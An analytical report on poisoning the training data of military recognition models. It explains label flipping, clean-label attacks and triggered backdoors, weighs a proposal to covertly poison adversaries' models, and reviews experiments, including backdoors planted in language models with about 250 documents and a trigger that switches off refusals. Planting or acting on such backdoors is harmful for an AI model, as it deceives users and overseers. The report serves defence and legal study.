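# Protecting military training data against poisoning: provenance, access control and validation

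## How military models learn from data, and what poisoning does to them

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It concerns armed forces because two kinds of military model learn from large collections of examples. Recognition models find and classify objects, such as vehicles, in images or other sensor data. Navigation models estimate a position or choose a route from sensor data and maps, which is useful where satellite navigation fails. Both kinds get their rules from the data rather than from programmers. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, starts from the premise that an attacker who controls the data therefore controls the model's decisions.

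Specialists disagree about how much data poisoning matters in war. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), treats it as a major strategic vulnerability. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested poisoning on a military vehicle detector at the Dutch research organisation TNO and doubted that it was practical. Judging between these views requires knowing at which stages of a model's life cycle an attacker could tamper with its data, and how that would affect the model.

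### From the camera to the deployed model

A training image might start as one frame of drone video showing a truck beside a road. The drone's crew receives the frame first, over a radio link. Data managers in the military service or an intelligence agency then archive it and record the time, place and sensor. Engineers later crop it, resize it and remove near-duplicates. Hershkovitz warns that this cleanup can do harm, because it may remove small irregularities that would have revealed tampering.

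Next, a labeller draws a box round the vehicle in the picture and enters the word "truck". In the United States much of this work goes to private firms, so a contractor's employee may well decide what the model learns from the picture. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, invited bids for its largest labelling contract to date, worth up to $708 million over as much as seven years. According to NGA (2024), the labels will support, among other things, its Maven programme, which applies computer vision to surveillance sensors. The contract went to Enabled Intelligence, then a five-year-old company (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025).

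Engineers at a company or a government laboratory then train a model on the labelled frame and thousands of others. Evaluators test the model on labelled pictures kept out of training. If it scores well enough, operators load it onto a drone or an analyst's workstation, where it produces detections from new footage. Some of that footage goes back into the archive for the next round of training. For this reason, the NSA guidance recommends fresh validation whenever new data enter a model, and the same protection for those data as for the original training set.

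The details vary between countries and programmes, but many people always handle the data. Testing the finished model offers limited protection because, as Hershkovitz points out, a well-designed attack doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on clean test pictures, so the model can pass certification with the fault still in it.

### How examples become behaviour

To a computer the photograph is a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of poisoned image classifiers, set out the standard account of what happens next. The model is a mathematical function, F, with a great many adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. It turns a picture x into a set of probabilities. Before training it might give the truck picture a probability of 0.5 for "tank", 0.3 for "car" and only 0.2 for "truck". The training program compares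 this answer with the label z and computes a loss, L, which is large when the labelled class received little probability. It then changes the weights slightly so that the loss shrinks, and does this over and over for all S pictures in the training set. The aim is to find

θ* = arg min over θ of Σ L(F_θ(x_i), z_i), summed from i = 1 to S,

or in words, the weights whose answers disagree least, in total, with the labels.

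That sum has no term for what actually stood beside the road, so a picture with a false label adds to it in the same way as a correctly labelled one, and training adjusts the weights to fit the false label too.

*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps major, explains training geometrically. Each training example is a point. Tanks form one cluster and trucks another, and training draws a boundary between them. The model then classifies a new picture by which side of the boundary it falls on. A diagram of this on paper has two dimensions, but a small image of a handwritten digit has 784, and a drone photograph has far more. This is why a change large enough to affect the model can look like faint noise to a person.

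A model needs a great many examples to draw a good boundary, and few armed forces have enough of their own. Liezenga and colleagues could not find a suitable set of military vehicle pictures, so they assembled a small one. They describe how military developers are adopting the civilian practice of starting from large open datasets and from pretrained models, which somebody else has already trained on general images. Developing a model without them takes extremely long and is sometimes impossible. The early layers of a pretrained model already respond to edges and shapes, so adapting it to a new task, called fine-tuning, is much faster than training from nothing. Gu and colleagues estimated in 2017 that fine-tuning could take a few hours on a single processor, while training from nothing often took weeks on many.

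Developers who rely on outside data, models or training services give outsiders a chance to poison the result. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, distinguishes between training from scratch on data collected from outside, fine-tuning a downloaded model, and outsourcing all of the training to another company. In the first case, anyone who handled the data could have poisoned it. Fine-tuning adds the risk that whoever trained the original model tampered with it, and outsourcing gives the other company control of everything except the final accuracy check. Fine-tuning also does not reliably remove faults already in the model. Gu and colleagues planted a hidden fault in a classifier of American road signs, and it still caused errors after they retrained the classifier on Swedish signs.

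### The kinds of poisoning

Suppose a model sorts pictures into tanks, trucks and civilian cars, and that its training set holds 9,000 pictures, 3,000 of each.

Label flipping is the simplest form of dirty-label poisoning, which is poisoning with false labels. Someone with access to the labelling tool marks a number of tanks as "truck" without changing the images. This shifts the boundary the model learns between the two classes, so it classifies some real tanks as trucks. Anyone who opens one of the altered files can see that the label is wrong, but the change may still go unnoticed. Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody can check a large open dataset in full by hand.

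In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes the pictures but every label still looks correct. In one version, which Strom lists as feature collision, the attacker chooses a tank picture for the model to misclassify. The attacker then alters some truck pictures very slightly, until the model's internal measurements of them resemble those of the tank. A reviewer still sees trucks labelled "truck", but training on these pictures shifts the model's boundary between the two classes, so that it classifies the chosen tank as a truck.

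Liezenga and colleagues consider this the more realistic scenario in general because the attacker needs access only to the raw pictures, though the changes must be both invisible and effective. They doubt that it fits the military case, where strict security protects data and cameras. Their doubt seems right for pictures that a service took and stored itself, but it is much less convincing for the open datasets that they say military developers are starting to use.

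A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Here the attacker might paste a chequered square onto some of the tank pictures and label them "civilian car". The easiest way for training to reduce the loss on those pictures is to associate the square with the label "civilian car". The model still labels tanks without the square correctly. Months later, a crew could paint the square on a turret to make the model mistake the tank for a car. Liezenga and colleagues chose to study this attack because the enemy can carry the trigger onto the battlefield as paint or a printed patch, without touching the defender's cameras or computers again. The attack can also work without false labels. Strom cites work in which a small black-and-white mark on correctly labelled pictures served as the trigger.

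Finally, an attacker may want to make the model worse overall. Scrambling labels across all three classes makes the model confuse tanks, trucks and cars with one another. Cinà and colleagues call this indiscriminate poisoning. It is the easiest kind to notice because accuracy falls on ordinary test pictures, and Liezenga and colleagues expect thorough testing to catch a model that fails on an entire class. A small loss of accuracy is harder to attribute to an attacker. Hershkovitz argues that gradual failures of this sort are mistaken for natural drift, the decline in performance that occurs as real-world conditions diverge from the training data.

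Real military systems usually have to detect objects as well as classify them. A detector finds each object, draws a box around it and then classifies it. An attacker can therefore make it misplace boxes, draw many false ones or miss objects entirely, as well as misclassify them. Most of the research concerns classifiers, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that findings about classifiers do not apply directly to detectors.

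The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. If the attacker put the chequered square on 90 of the 9,000 pictures, the rate is 1 per cent. The same 90 make up 3 per cent of the 3,000 pictures of tanks, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows which total it is a share of.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. If testers photograph 200 tanks bearing the square and the model labels 150 of them "civilian car", the rate is 75 per cent. The testers should also photograph the same tanks without the square, because if the model labels 10 of those as cars, 5 percentage points of that rate may be ordinary error. The same model might still classify 570 of 600 unmarked test pictures correctly, or 95 per cent, just as a clean model would, so an acceptance test that measured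 only this accuracy would miss the poisoning. For indiscriminate poisoning, the natural measure is the fall in accuracy.

### Poisoning is not evasion

An evasion attack makes a finished model err by altering the inputs it receives in use. It leaves the training data untouched, so screening that data does not prevent it. In Strom's geometric terms, evasion pushes a point across the boundary, whereas poisoning moves the boundary. The two attacks can look identical, since both may end with a strange pattern on a tank, but they are prepared differently. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can choose almost any trigger, including an inconspicuous one. An attacker relying on evasion has to calculate a pattern that exploits weaknesses already in the model, which requires either the model itself or a surrogate model that the attacker has built to resemble it.

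Military writing often confuses poisoning with evasion. A 2022 article in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that poisoning is already real, and its first example is that Google's algorithms mistook turtles for rifles. That result comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), and it is an example of evasion because the researchers did not alter any training data. They computed a colour pattern for a turtle's surface, 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from many angles. InceptionV3, a standard pretrained classifier that they left unchanged, labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. It classified an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time.

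The same article describes poisoned stop-sign pictures in the training set of a self-driving car and credits students at Texas A&M University, without naming a study. The closest match is *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020), which comes from that university, uses road signs as its illustration and reports the same 100 per cent success. If this is the study meant, the article has the mechanism wrong. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot reach the training data. The attacker instead adds a module of 32 artificial neurons to a finished model, and the module overrides the model's answer when a pattern of four by four pixels appears. Because this attack tampers with the model file, even a perfect record of the training data would not reveal it.

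Hershkovitz's memorandum makes a similar slip. It presents a "Post-it on a stop sign" as a trigger that activates latent poisoning, and cites Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The attack in that paper was also evasion, because the two road-sign classifiers the researchers built were not poisoned. They computed a pattern of black and white stickers that resembled graffiti and put the stickers on a real stop sign. The target classifier misread the sign as intended in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. Hershkovitz does write of "poisoned or brittle" models, and "brittle" describes these classifiers fairly.

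Gu and colleagues ran the Post-it experiment. They poisoned a sign classifier so that a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign worked as a trigger, while accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1 per cent. A footnote in their paper contrasts this with the sticker attack, which assumed a network that had not been tampered with. The memorandum in effect credits the Post-it experiment to the wrong paper. The experiment also assumes a strong attacker who runs the entire training process, which takes far more access than adding a few pictures to an archive. The success rates of the turtle and the graffiti stickers are not evidence of how well poisoning works.

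### Confidentiality and integrity

Poisoning is an attack on the integrity of data, which depends on keeping the wrong people from changing them. Much of military information security grew up around confidentiality, which means keeping the wrong people from reading data, and it is easy to overlook that secret data can still be poisoned.

Encryption, which scrambles data so that only holders of a key can read them, does not stop an authorised labeller from poisoning a dataset. It may protect an archive of tank pictures completely from outsiders, and some kinds also reveal changes that an outsider makes to the stored files. But a labeller with a valid account still sees the pictures in readable form and can mark a tank as a truck.

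The reverse case is just as common. A public dataset has no confidentiality, but its publisher can protect its integrity by issuing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. Anyone can view the pictures and check that they match the published version. The NSA guidance therefore lists encryption separately from hashes and from digital signatures, which are codes made with a secret key that show who approved a piece of data and that it has not changed since. A matching hash proves only that the data have not changed since somebody computed the hash, so if the data were already poisoned by then, the hash will match the poisoned version.

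The word "integrity" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Security engineers use it for a property of the data, while Cinà and colleagues also use it to classify the effects of an attack. They call it an integrity violation when an attack gets through while the system otherwise works normally, as with a backdoor, and an availability violation when the system stops being useful to anyone.

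The two protections are separate, but losing one can help an attacker defeat the other. A spy who copies the tank archive changes nothing in it, so every hash will still match. But the spy's employers can train a surrogate model on the copy, use it to work out which altered pictures would have the most effect, and then look for a way to get those pictures into a later training set. For this reason, the *Proceedings* article advises armed forces to conceal how, where and from whom they collect data. Concealment makes it harder for an attacker to choose a point of entry, but it does little against someone who already works at one.

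## The case that poisoning is a usable weapon of war

The 2022 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine concerned the risk that poisoned data might lead the United States to field unreliable or dangerous machines. Conti (2025), in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, argues that American agencies should secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese or Russian military models in peacetime, so that the models would perform badly in a later war. Conti is a US Army lawyer who wrote in a personal capacity for West Point's Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare.

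Conti expects poisoning an adversary's training data to cost little, while the victim would have to spend heavily to find and remove the poison. The United States could also deny involvement, especially if a human agent poisoned the data inside a foreign laboratory or contractor. The damage would be in place before the fighting began, so enemy drones might misidentify American vehicles from the first day. If enemy commanders came to distrust their targeting software, they might go back to slower human methods.

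Conti rejects the claim that poisoning will "ensure misidentification", says only that it "may statistically increase the likelihood" of it, and prefers to combine poisoning with camouflage and decoys. A model that used to miss 10 American tanks in every 100 might now miss 20, but no crew could count on its tank being missed.

Conti also admits that China and Russia are getting better at checking datasets and monitoring models, which makes sustained poisoning harder. Conti's proposed remedies are slower and smaller alterations, backdoors, and recruiting an engineer on the enemy's side. Conti rates the engineer as the most likely to succeed but also the most difficult and risky. This weakens the argument that poisoning is cheap, because running an agent in a foreign weapons laboratory costs much more than altering a file. As evidence that such access is possible, Conti cites Paul Scharre's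 book *Four Battlegrounds*, which reports that over 90 per cent of the Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay there after graduating. That is weak evidence, because people who stay in America are not working in Chinese military laboratories.

Conti calls the United States itself particularly vulnerable to poisoning because its armed forces and their suppliers rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Poisoned data could make a surveillance model misread terrain, a recognition model mistake friendly troops for enemies, or a logistics program give critical supplies a low priority. Conti concludes that the country needs both defences and an offensive capability. One could as easily conclude that this dependence gives the United States more to lose than its rivals if poisoning becomes normal, but Conti does not compare how exposed each side is.

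### The legal argument

Conti's legal reasoning starts from Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the US government's role. Secretly degrading a foreign army's models fits that definition, so the president would have to approve the operation in a formal finding and notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead the operation, and the Defense Department would supply technical help. Conti cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent for this arrangement. The work could begin in peacetime because American doctrine provides for "preparation of the environment", meaning secret groundwork for possible later operations.

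Conti relies on a Defense Department manual that permits accessing and exploiting foreign military technology, and reads that permission as covering sabotage too. This step looks weak because the manual governs intelligence activities and does not define any cyber techniques, and copying an enemy's dataset is different from altering it. The authority to poison data therefore has to come mostly from the president's finding.

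Conti applies three principles from the law of armed conflict. They do not bind the United States in this way before a war, but Conti adopts them as policy to keep the operation defensible and guide its design. Distinction means targeting models with military purposes, such as one that identifies military vehicles, and leaving civilian systems alone. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military advantage. Since a poisoned weapon might hit the wrong thing, planners should make the trigger work only in narrowly defined military situations. Necessity requires a concrete military advantage, which Conti finds in the enemy's poorer decisions and reduced confidence in its AI.

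Title 50 settles only whether American law allows the operation. In *Attacking Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2024) considered how international law would treat an American operation against the data China uses to develop AI. They think poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force under the United Nations Charter. It could still breach the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Whether it did would depend on its purpose, since corrupting data to dictate China's actions might be coercion, but a carefully limited operation might not be. Corn and Jensen add that they are not advocating such operations.

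*Year Ahead 2026 – Poisoned Wells Before The War* (White, 2026) is the closest published reply to Conti. White thinks that the law of armed conflict adequately covers poisoning during a war, but that states would poison data beforehand, when that law does not yet apply. Later harm does not bring the earlier act under it. White therefore turns to the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war under which principles of humanity still apply in cases that no treaty covers. This clause, too, is usually read as applying only in armed conflict. White would like to extend it to peacetime, but accepts that this would not produce detailed rules or help identify a culprit.

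White also credits Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, with the conclusion that poisoning falls into a legal gap. This seems inconsistent with *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Bobenrieth, 2025), which reports on an expert panel. The panel concluded that AI may make existing obligations more complex without changing how the law applies, and it discussed poisoning mainly as a risk that commanders must weigh when they use AI. But the panel was considering wartime operations, so its conclusion does not contradict White's point about peacetime.

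### Dormant poison and shared sources

Hershkovitz writes about defence, but makes larger claims than Conti about what poisoning could achieve. A backdoor's trigger could be something that appears only in war, such as a pattern on enemy vehicles or a particular kind of radio interference. Peacetime tests would never include it, so the poison could lie dormant for years in a model that otherwise worked well. Hershkovitz argues that this undermines deterrence, because a government cannot threaten to punish an attack it has not noticed.

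Dormant poison might help a state to fight a war, but it would do little to prevent one because it depends on secrecy. A state cannot deter anyone with a backdoor that nobody knows about, and announcing it would prompt the victim to look for it.

Hershkovitz's second argument is that a single poisoned model or dataset could end up in many systems, including classified ones, because defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models. The attacker would not have to break into a classified network. This potential scale is the main reason the memorandum treats poisoning as a strategic problem rather than a fault in one weapon.

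The third concern is space, where Hershkovitz argues that human observers and other sensors cannot check a satellite model's output, so a poisoned model might distort assessments for months. That seems too strong, because analysts can compare one satellite's pictures with another's or with reports from the ground, although not for every detection. The danger is more plausible for remote places that few other sensors cover.

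Part of the case rests on experiments. Gu and colleagues showed that a model with a backdoor can keep almost the same accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Hershkovitz cites work in which 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich demonstrated ways to get altered material into widely used public datasets.

The military consequences are hypothetical. Besides the Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich work, the memorandum's main cases are a Russian propaganda network, a study in which researchers corrupted data for a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to post racist messages within 16 hours of its launch in 2016. None of them involves a military model. Hershkovitz cites Conti, among others, for the effects on target recognition, space sensing, logistics and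 commanders' confidence, but Conti reports no experiments. The two works agree partly because Hershkovitz draws on Conti, so they should not count as independent support.

The argument about lost trust is especially weak. Hershkovitz states that even suspicion of poisoning slows leaders down, yet also lists how organisations respond to suspected poisoning among the questions that still need research. An attacker can try to undermine trust or to keep a backdoor secret, but would struggle to do both with the same poison. Commanders who do not know about a backdoor will go on trusting the model, and those who suspect one have a reason to search for it.

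### Statements and operations

Chinese military writers have discussed the idea for years. A commentary in PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), observed that algorithms built on large datasets remain fragile when exposed to "toxic" data. Another, in PLA Daily (2021), predicted that deception through data would spread from people to machines, in peace as well as war. It gave the historical example of the Normandy landings. To hide where they would land, the Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there. Both commentaries warned Chinese readers about risks to their own side.

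Later Chinese writing openly treats poisoning as a means of attack. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), a PLA Daily series in May 2025 described "counter-AI warfare" against an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power. One method was to slip corrupted examples into the data. A 2024 study by PLA researchers listed data pollution and backdoors among its techniques.

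The exercises that Defense One describes show that the PLA practises fooling military AI, but not that it can poison the data used to train it. In one exercise, at the Zhurihe training ground, the Red side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at the decoys, which revealed the positions of Blue's own guns. Red had knocked out more than half of Blue's fire units by the time the controllers halted the exercise. Red deceived finished systems through their sensors, without changing any training data.

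*A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by the Taiwanese author 張志威 (Zhang Zhiwei), makes a proposal much like Conti's. The article, published in a Taiwanese naval journal, urges Taiwan's navy to use data pollution and tactical deception against the AI in China's wargaming systems. NATO's position, judging by its published strategy, is defensive. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) lists the alliance's 2021 AI strategy among the military documents that treat countermeasures against AI as a major concern.

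Reports of actual poisoning concern civilian models. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large language models. China's Ministry of State Security had already warned about contaminated training data in August 2025, as Zou (2025) reported in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, but the warning covered false and biased content of every kind, whether or not anyone had planted it. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) describes how Russia's Pravda network of propaganda sites influenced popular chatbots. This is an example of an operation rather than a statement, but influencing a chatbot by publishing masses of articles is very different from making a drone overlook a tank.

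Writers who repeat a proposal can easily end up presenting it as fact. Inside Telecom covered Conti's suggestion under the headline *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon*. Wang, Makanju and Shao (2026), in *AI Warfare*, cite a discussion of American military scenarios, then write that "this case demonstrates" how central control over data is to AI warfare. A scenario can show that an attack is conceivable, but not how well it would work.

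### Could an attacker rely on it?

A poisoner can usually test an attack only on a surrogate model, whereas gunners can test a new shell on a range, and may never learn how the attack affected the real model. Kwik points out that attackers often cannot find out which wrong label they have caused, because they have no access to the finished system. An attacker who only wants to lower a model's accuracy will not know when, where or how the enemy will use the model.

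Suppose, with invented numbers, that poisoned pictures have an even chance of passing each of three stages: entering the training set, surviving its clean-up, and shaping a model that is still in service when war comes. If the backdoor then works 80 per cent of the time, the chance that it works on a given occasion is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10 per cent. A laboratory's attack success rate corresponds only to the last factor. A commander could not plan an assault around such odds, but an intelligence agency might still find them worth a small outlay, which fits Conti's modest claim better than the word "weapon" does.

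Retraining adds to the uncertainty. White describes poison as extremely difficult or even impossible to remove fully, but offers no test of this. Gu and colleagues did find that their road-sign backdoor survived fine-tuning on new data. If the poisoned pictures stay in the archive, even a model trained from scratch can learn the same fault again. A new model trained entirely on clean data, without starting from a poisoned pretrained model, will not learn it. An attacker who plants poison years ahead cannot know which of these will happen, and the longer the poison lies dormant, the more chances the defender has to replace the model.

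### Civilians in the way

Conti relies on careful targeting to protect civilians, but this is hard to reconcile with the spread that Hershkovitz describes. If a Chinese weapons laboratory can download a public dataset, so can a hospital, a carmaker or an American contractor, and the poison may reach them too. White considers this an important difference from older sabotage. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel does little harm to civilians, but poisoned data can reach civilian systems because military and civilian developers share and reuse data. An attacker could confine the damage by poisoning a dataset that only the enemy's forces hold, but that requires inside access, which makes an operation expensive and risky. A trigger found only on the battlefield would also help, because civilian models would rarely encounter it.

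The direction of the error also matters, because a weapon that fails to recognise American tanks will fire less often, while one that mistakes buses for tanks will fire at buses. Kwik proposes that interfering with an enemy's AI should count as an attack if the person responsible can foresee that violence will result. That person would then have an attacker's legal duties, including weighing the likely harm to civilians. Making a weapon overlook vehicles raises few difficulties under this test. Making it generally more aggressive, when the enemy will decide later how to use it, would probably be too indefinite to count as an attack, though the poisoner might still breach a general duty of care towards civilians. Backdoors are the most likely to count because the attacker controls when and how the error occurs.

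The narrow trigger Conti advises protects civilians, but it also gives the attacker the kind of control that, Kwik argues, brings legal responsibility for the weapon's actions. Lawyers have not settled the point. Under the Oslo Manual of 2020, an expert statement of the law of armed conflict, responsibility for indiscriminate strikes would pass to the interfering side only if it intended them. Kwik thinks it is enough that the side could foresee them. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, Boothby (2026) sees a strong case that a state should be treated as the attacker if it takes over an enemy weapon and uses it. Boothby doubts that a state becomes the attacker by merely deflecting the weapon, and leaves the many cases in between open.

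The choice of false label can also be unlawful. The chequered square in the earlier example made a model classify a tank as a civilian car, and civilians have legal protection from attack. White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, argue that it is perfidy to trick an enemy's system into recognising a protected status and then exploit the resulting restraint to kill or injure people. Perfidy is the betrayal of an enemy's trust in the protections of the law of war. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that the rule covers only deceiving humans, so specialists' views are still changing. The 2026 article is about false signals rather than poisoned training data, but its reasoning seems to cover a planted backdoor too, so a label such as "tree" would be legally safer for a poisoner than "civilian car".

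### If the victim finds out

Conti accepts that if a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States, especially after finding traces of interference. An army whose model had failed for ordinary reasons could make the same accusation, and a country with a known poisoning programme would have trouble refuting it.

Discovery could also make a crisis worse. Since Conti presents poisoning as groundwork for later military operations, a government that found a backdoor in its targeting model would have good reason to see it as preparation for war. The 2020 commentary in PLA Daily warned that military AI would leave less time for decisions and so increase the temptation to strike first, though it did not connect this danger with poisoning. A government that doubted its own weapons might strike before the enemy could exploit the fault, or it might hold back. Hershkovitz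 calls for wargames to study how decision-makers behave when poisoning has distorted their information, and such games would be a sensible way to find out which reaction is more likely.

The victim may not have a legal response ready either. *Zero Day Delivery Hacking Risks and the Use of Machine Learning* (2024), an American article on military logistics software, points out that after a hack the government and its contractors may not know what legal options they have or who should pursue them. It adds that disagreements between agencies have kept the United States from developing clear legal positions on cyber operations. If the victim has not worked out its response, an attacker is unlikely to predict it.

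## How much poisoned data a recognition model takes

Any plan to poison an enemy's models depends on altering enough training data to change how those models behave. Sceptics doubt this is possible, because armed forces guard their data and an attacker will probably reach only a few of the images. If a few are not enough, they argue, the attacker has to alter a large share, which lowers a model's accuracy so much that testers will notice.

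### The sceptics' case

Part of this argument comes from research on evasion, which means hiding objects from finished models. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that such attacks threaten the US Defense Department less than academic papers imply. They attached printed patterns, computed to confuse three detectors, to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone as it drove through remote country. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detectors. Patterns added digitally to test images cut detection almost to zero, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, because its camera could no longer resolve them. At the distances surveillance aircraft operate from, the attacker might need a pattern at least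 the size of a football field.

A backdoor's trigger also has to be visible to the camera, but a poisoner can choose a mark coarse enough to show up at a distance.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated that if an attack hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames, a detector would still find it once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes errors in different frames are independent, which is probably wrong because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A detector that misses the vehicle in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

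The RAND study left out attacks that require breaking into the defender's network, noting that an intruder could do more destructive things there than alter pixels. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, for an attacker who already has access, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its model. Neither claim contradicts Hershkovitz's point that poisoned public data can reach a model without a break-in, because both concern attackers who already have access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which advises the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against probably most such attacks, but accepts that testing cannot cover everything.

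In 2023, researchers at FOI, Sweden's defence research agency, poisoned training images so that a model classified some tanks as cars, according to the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. ETN reports that the attacker needed only a rough idea of what kind of system the target was. The researchers saw few signs that anyone was using such attacks in practice. ETN does not give a poisoning rate, so its account does not show how much poisoned data the attack takes.

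### The TNO experiment

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO measured how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a recognition model. Their dataset, MilCivVeh, holds 1,456 publicly available pictures with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They fine-tuned two pretrained detectors from the widely used YOLO family, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on these pictures for 30 epochs, or complete passes through the training set.

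The attack was a version of the BadDet method. The researchers blended a small colourful square into the top-left corner of some training pictures and changed their labels to "military truck". They wanted the detector to classify any vehicle as a truck whenever the square appeared. They tried nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels across, and poisoned 30 or 40 per cent of the training pictures. For YOLOv10 they also tried 20 per cent.

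They then measured each detector's F1 score on clean pictures and the attack success rate on pictures that all bore the square. The F1 score combines the share of the detector's answers that were right with the share of objects it found. The table shows the most successful run at each poisoning rate, followed by the range across all nine sizes.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Best attack success rate | Size of square in that run | F1 score in that run | Success across all sizes |
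|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | – | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 15 pixels | 80.1 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 50 pixels | 71.5 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | – | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 30 pixels | 87.9 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 10 pixels | 79.9 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 35 pixels | 69.1 | 37.1–49.5% |

These are poor results for an attacker. The only run that succeeded more than half the time lowered YOLOv3's accuracy by almost 23 points, which an ordinary acceptance test on correctly labelled pictures would reveal. The size of the square made no consistent difference. With YOLOv10, the smallest square did best by more than 15 points at 30 per cent, but a much larger one did best at 40 per cent. Liezenga and colleagues infer that an attacker would need trial and error to find a good setting and would struggle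 to do that unnoticed.

The trigger may have contributed little to even the best results, because the poisoned detectors also misclassified many clean pictures as trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than that for pictures containing the trigger.

The false labels can explain this. At a 30 per cent poisoning rate, the training set contains hundreds of pictures in which a plainly visible tank or car is labelled "truck". Training can reduce the loss by associating the square with that label, but also by associating turrets or car bodies with it. The attack success rate includes errors from both associations. Liezenga and colleagues tried the 20 per cent rate to separate the two effects, but the success rate fell to 10 per cent or less, so there were few errors to analyse. They concluded that the mislabelling, rather than the square, seemed to cause the errors. Training a detector on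 the same false labels without any squares would have tested this directly.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against one crude attack, but much weaker evidence about backdoors in general. In the original tests of BadDet, also at a 30 per cent poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 48.5 per cent of the time on one large civilian dataset and 75.7 per cent on another. MilCivVeh is small, its vehicles fill much of the frame, and most of its pictures were taken from the ground rather than the air. Liezenga and colleagues add that stealthier clean-label attacks already work on classifiers at lower poisoning rates, and would be a much greater risk if someone adapted them to detectors.

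### A fixed number instead of a fixed share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that clean data hardly dilute the poison in language models, which makes the poisoning rate a less natural measure for them. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models also received more text, as is normal practice.

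Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-weight one.

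In another experiment, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same and varied only the data, so a larger model's ability to learn more from each example could not offset the dilution. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This may be the more relevant result for armed forces, whose developers often fine-tune existing models.

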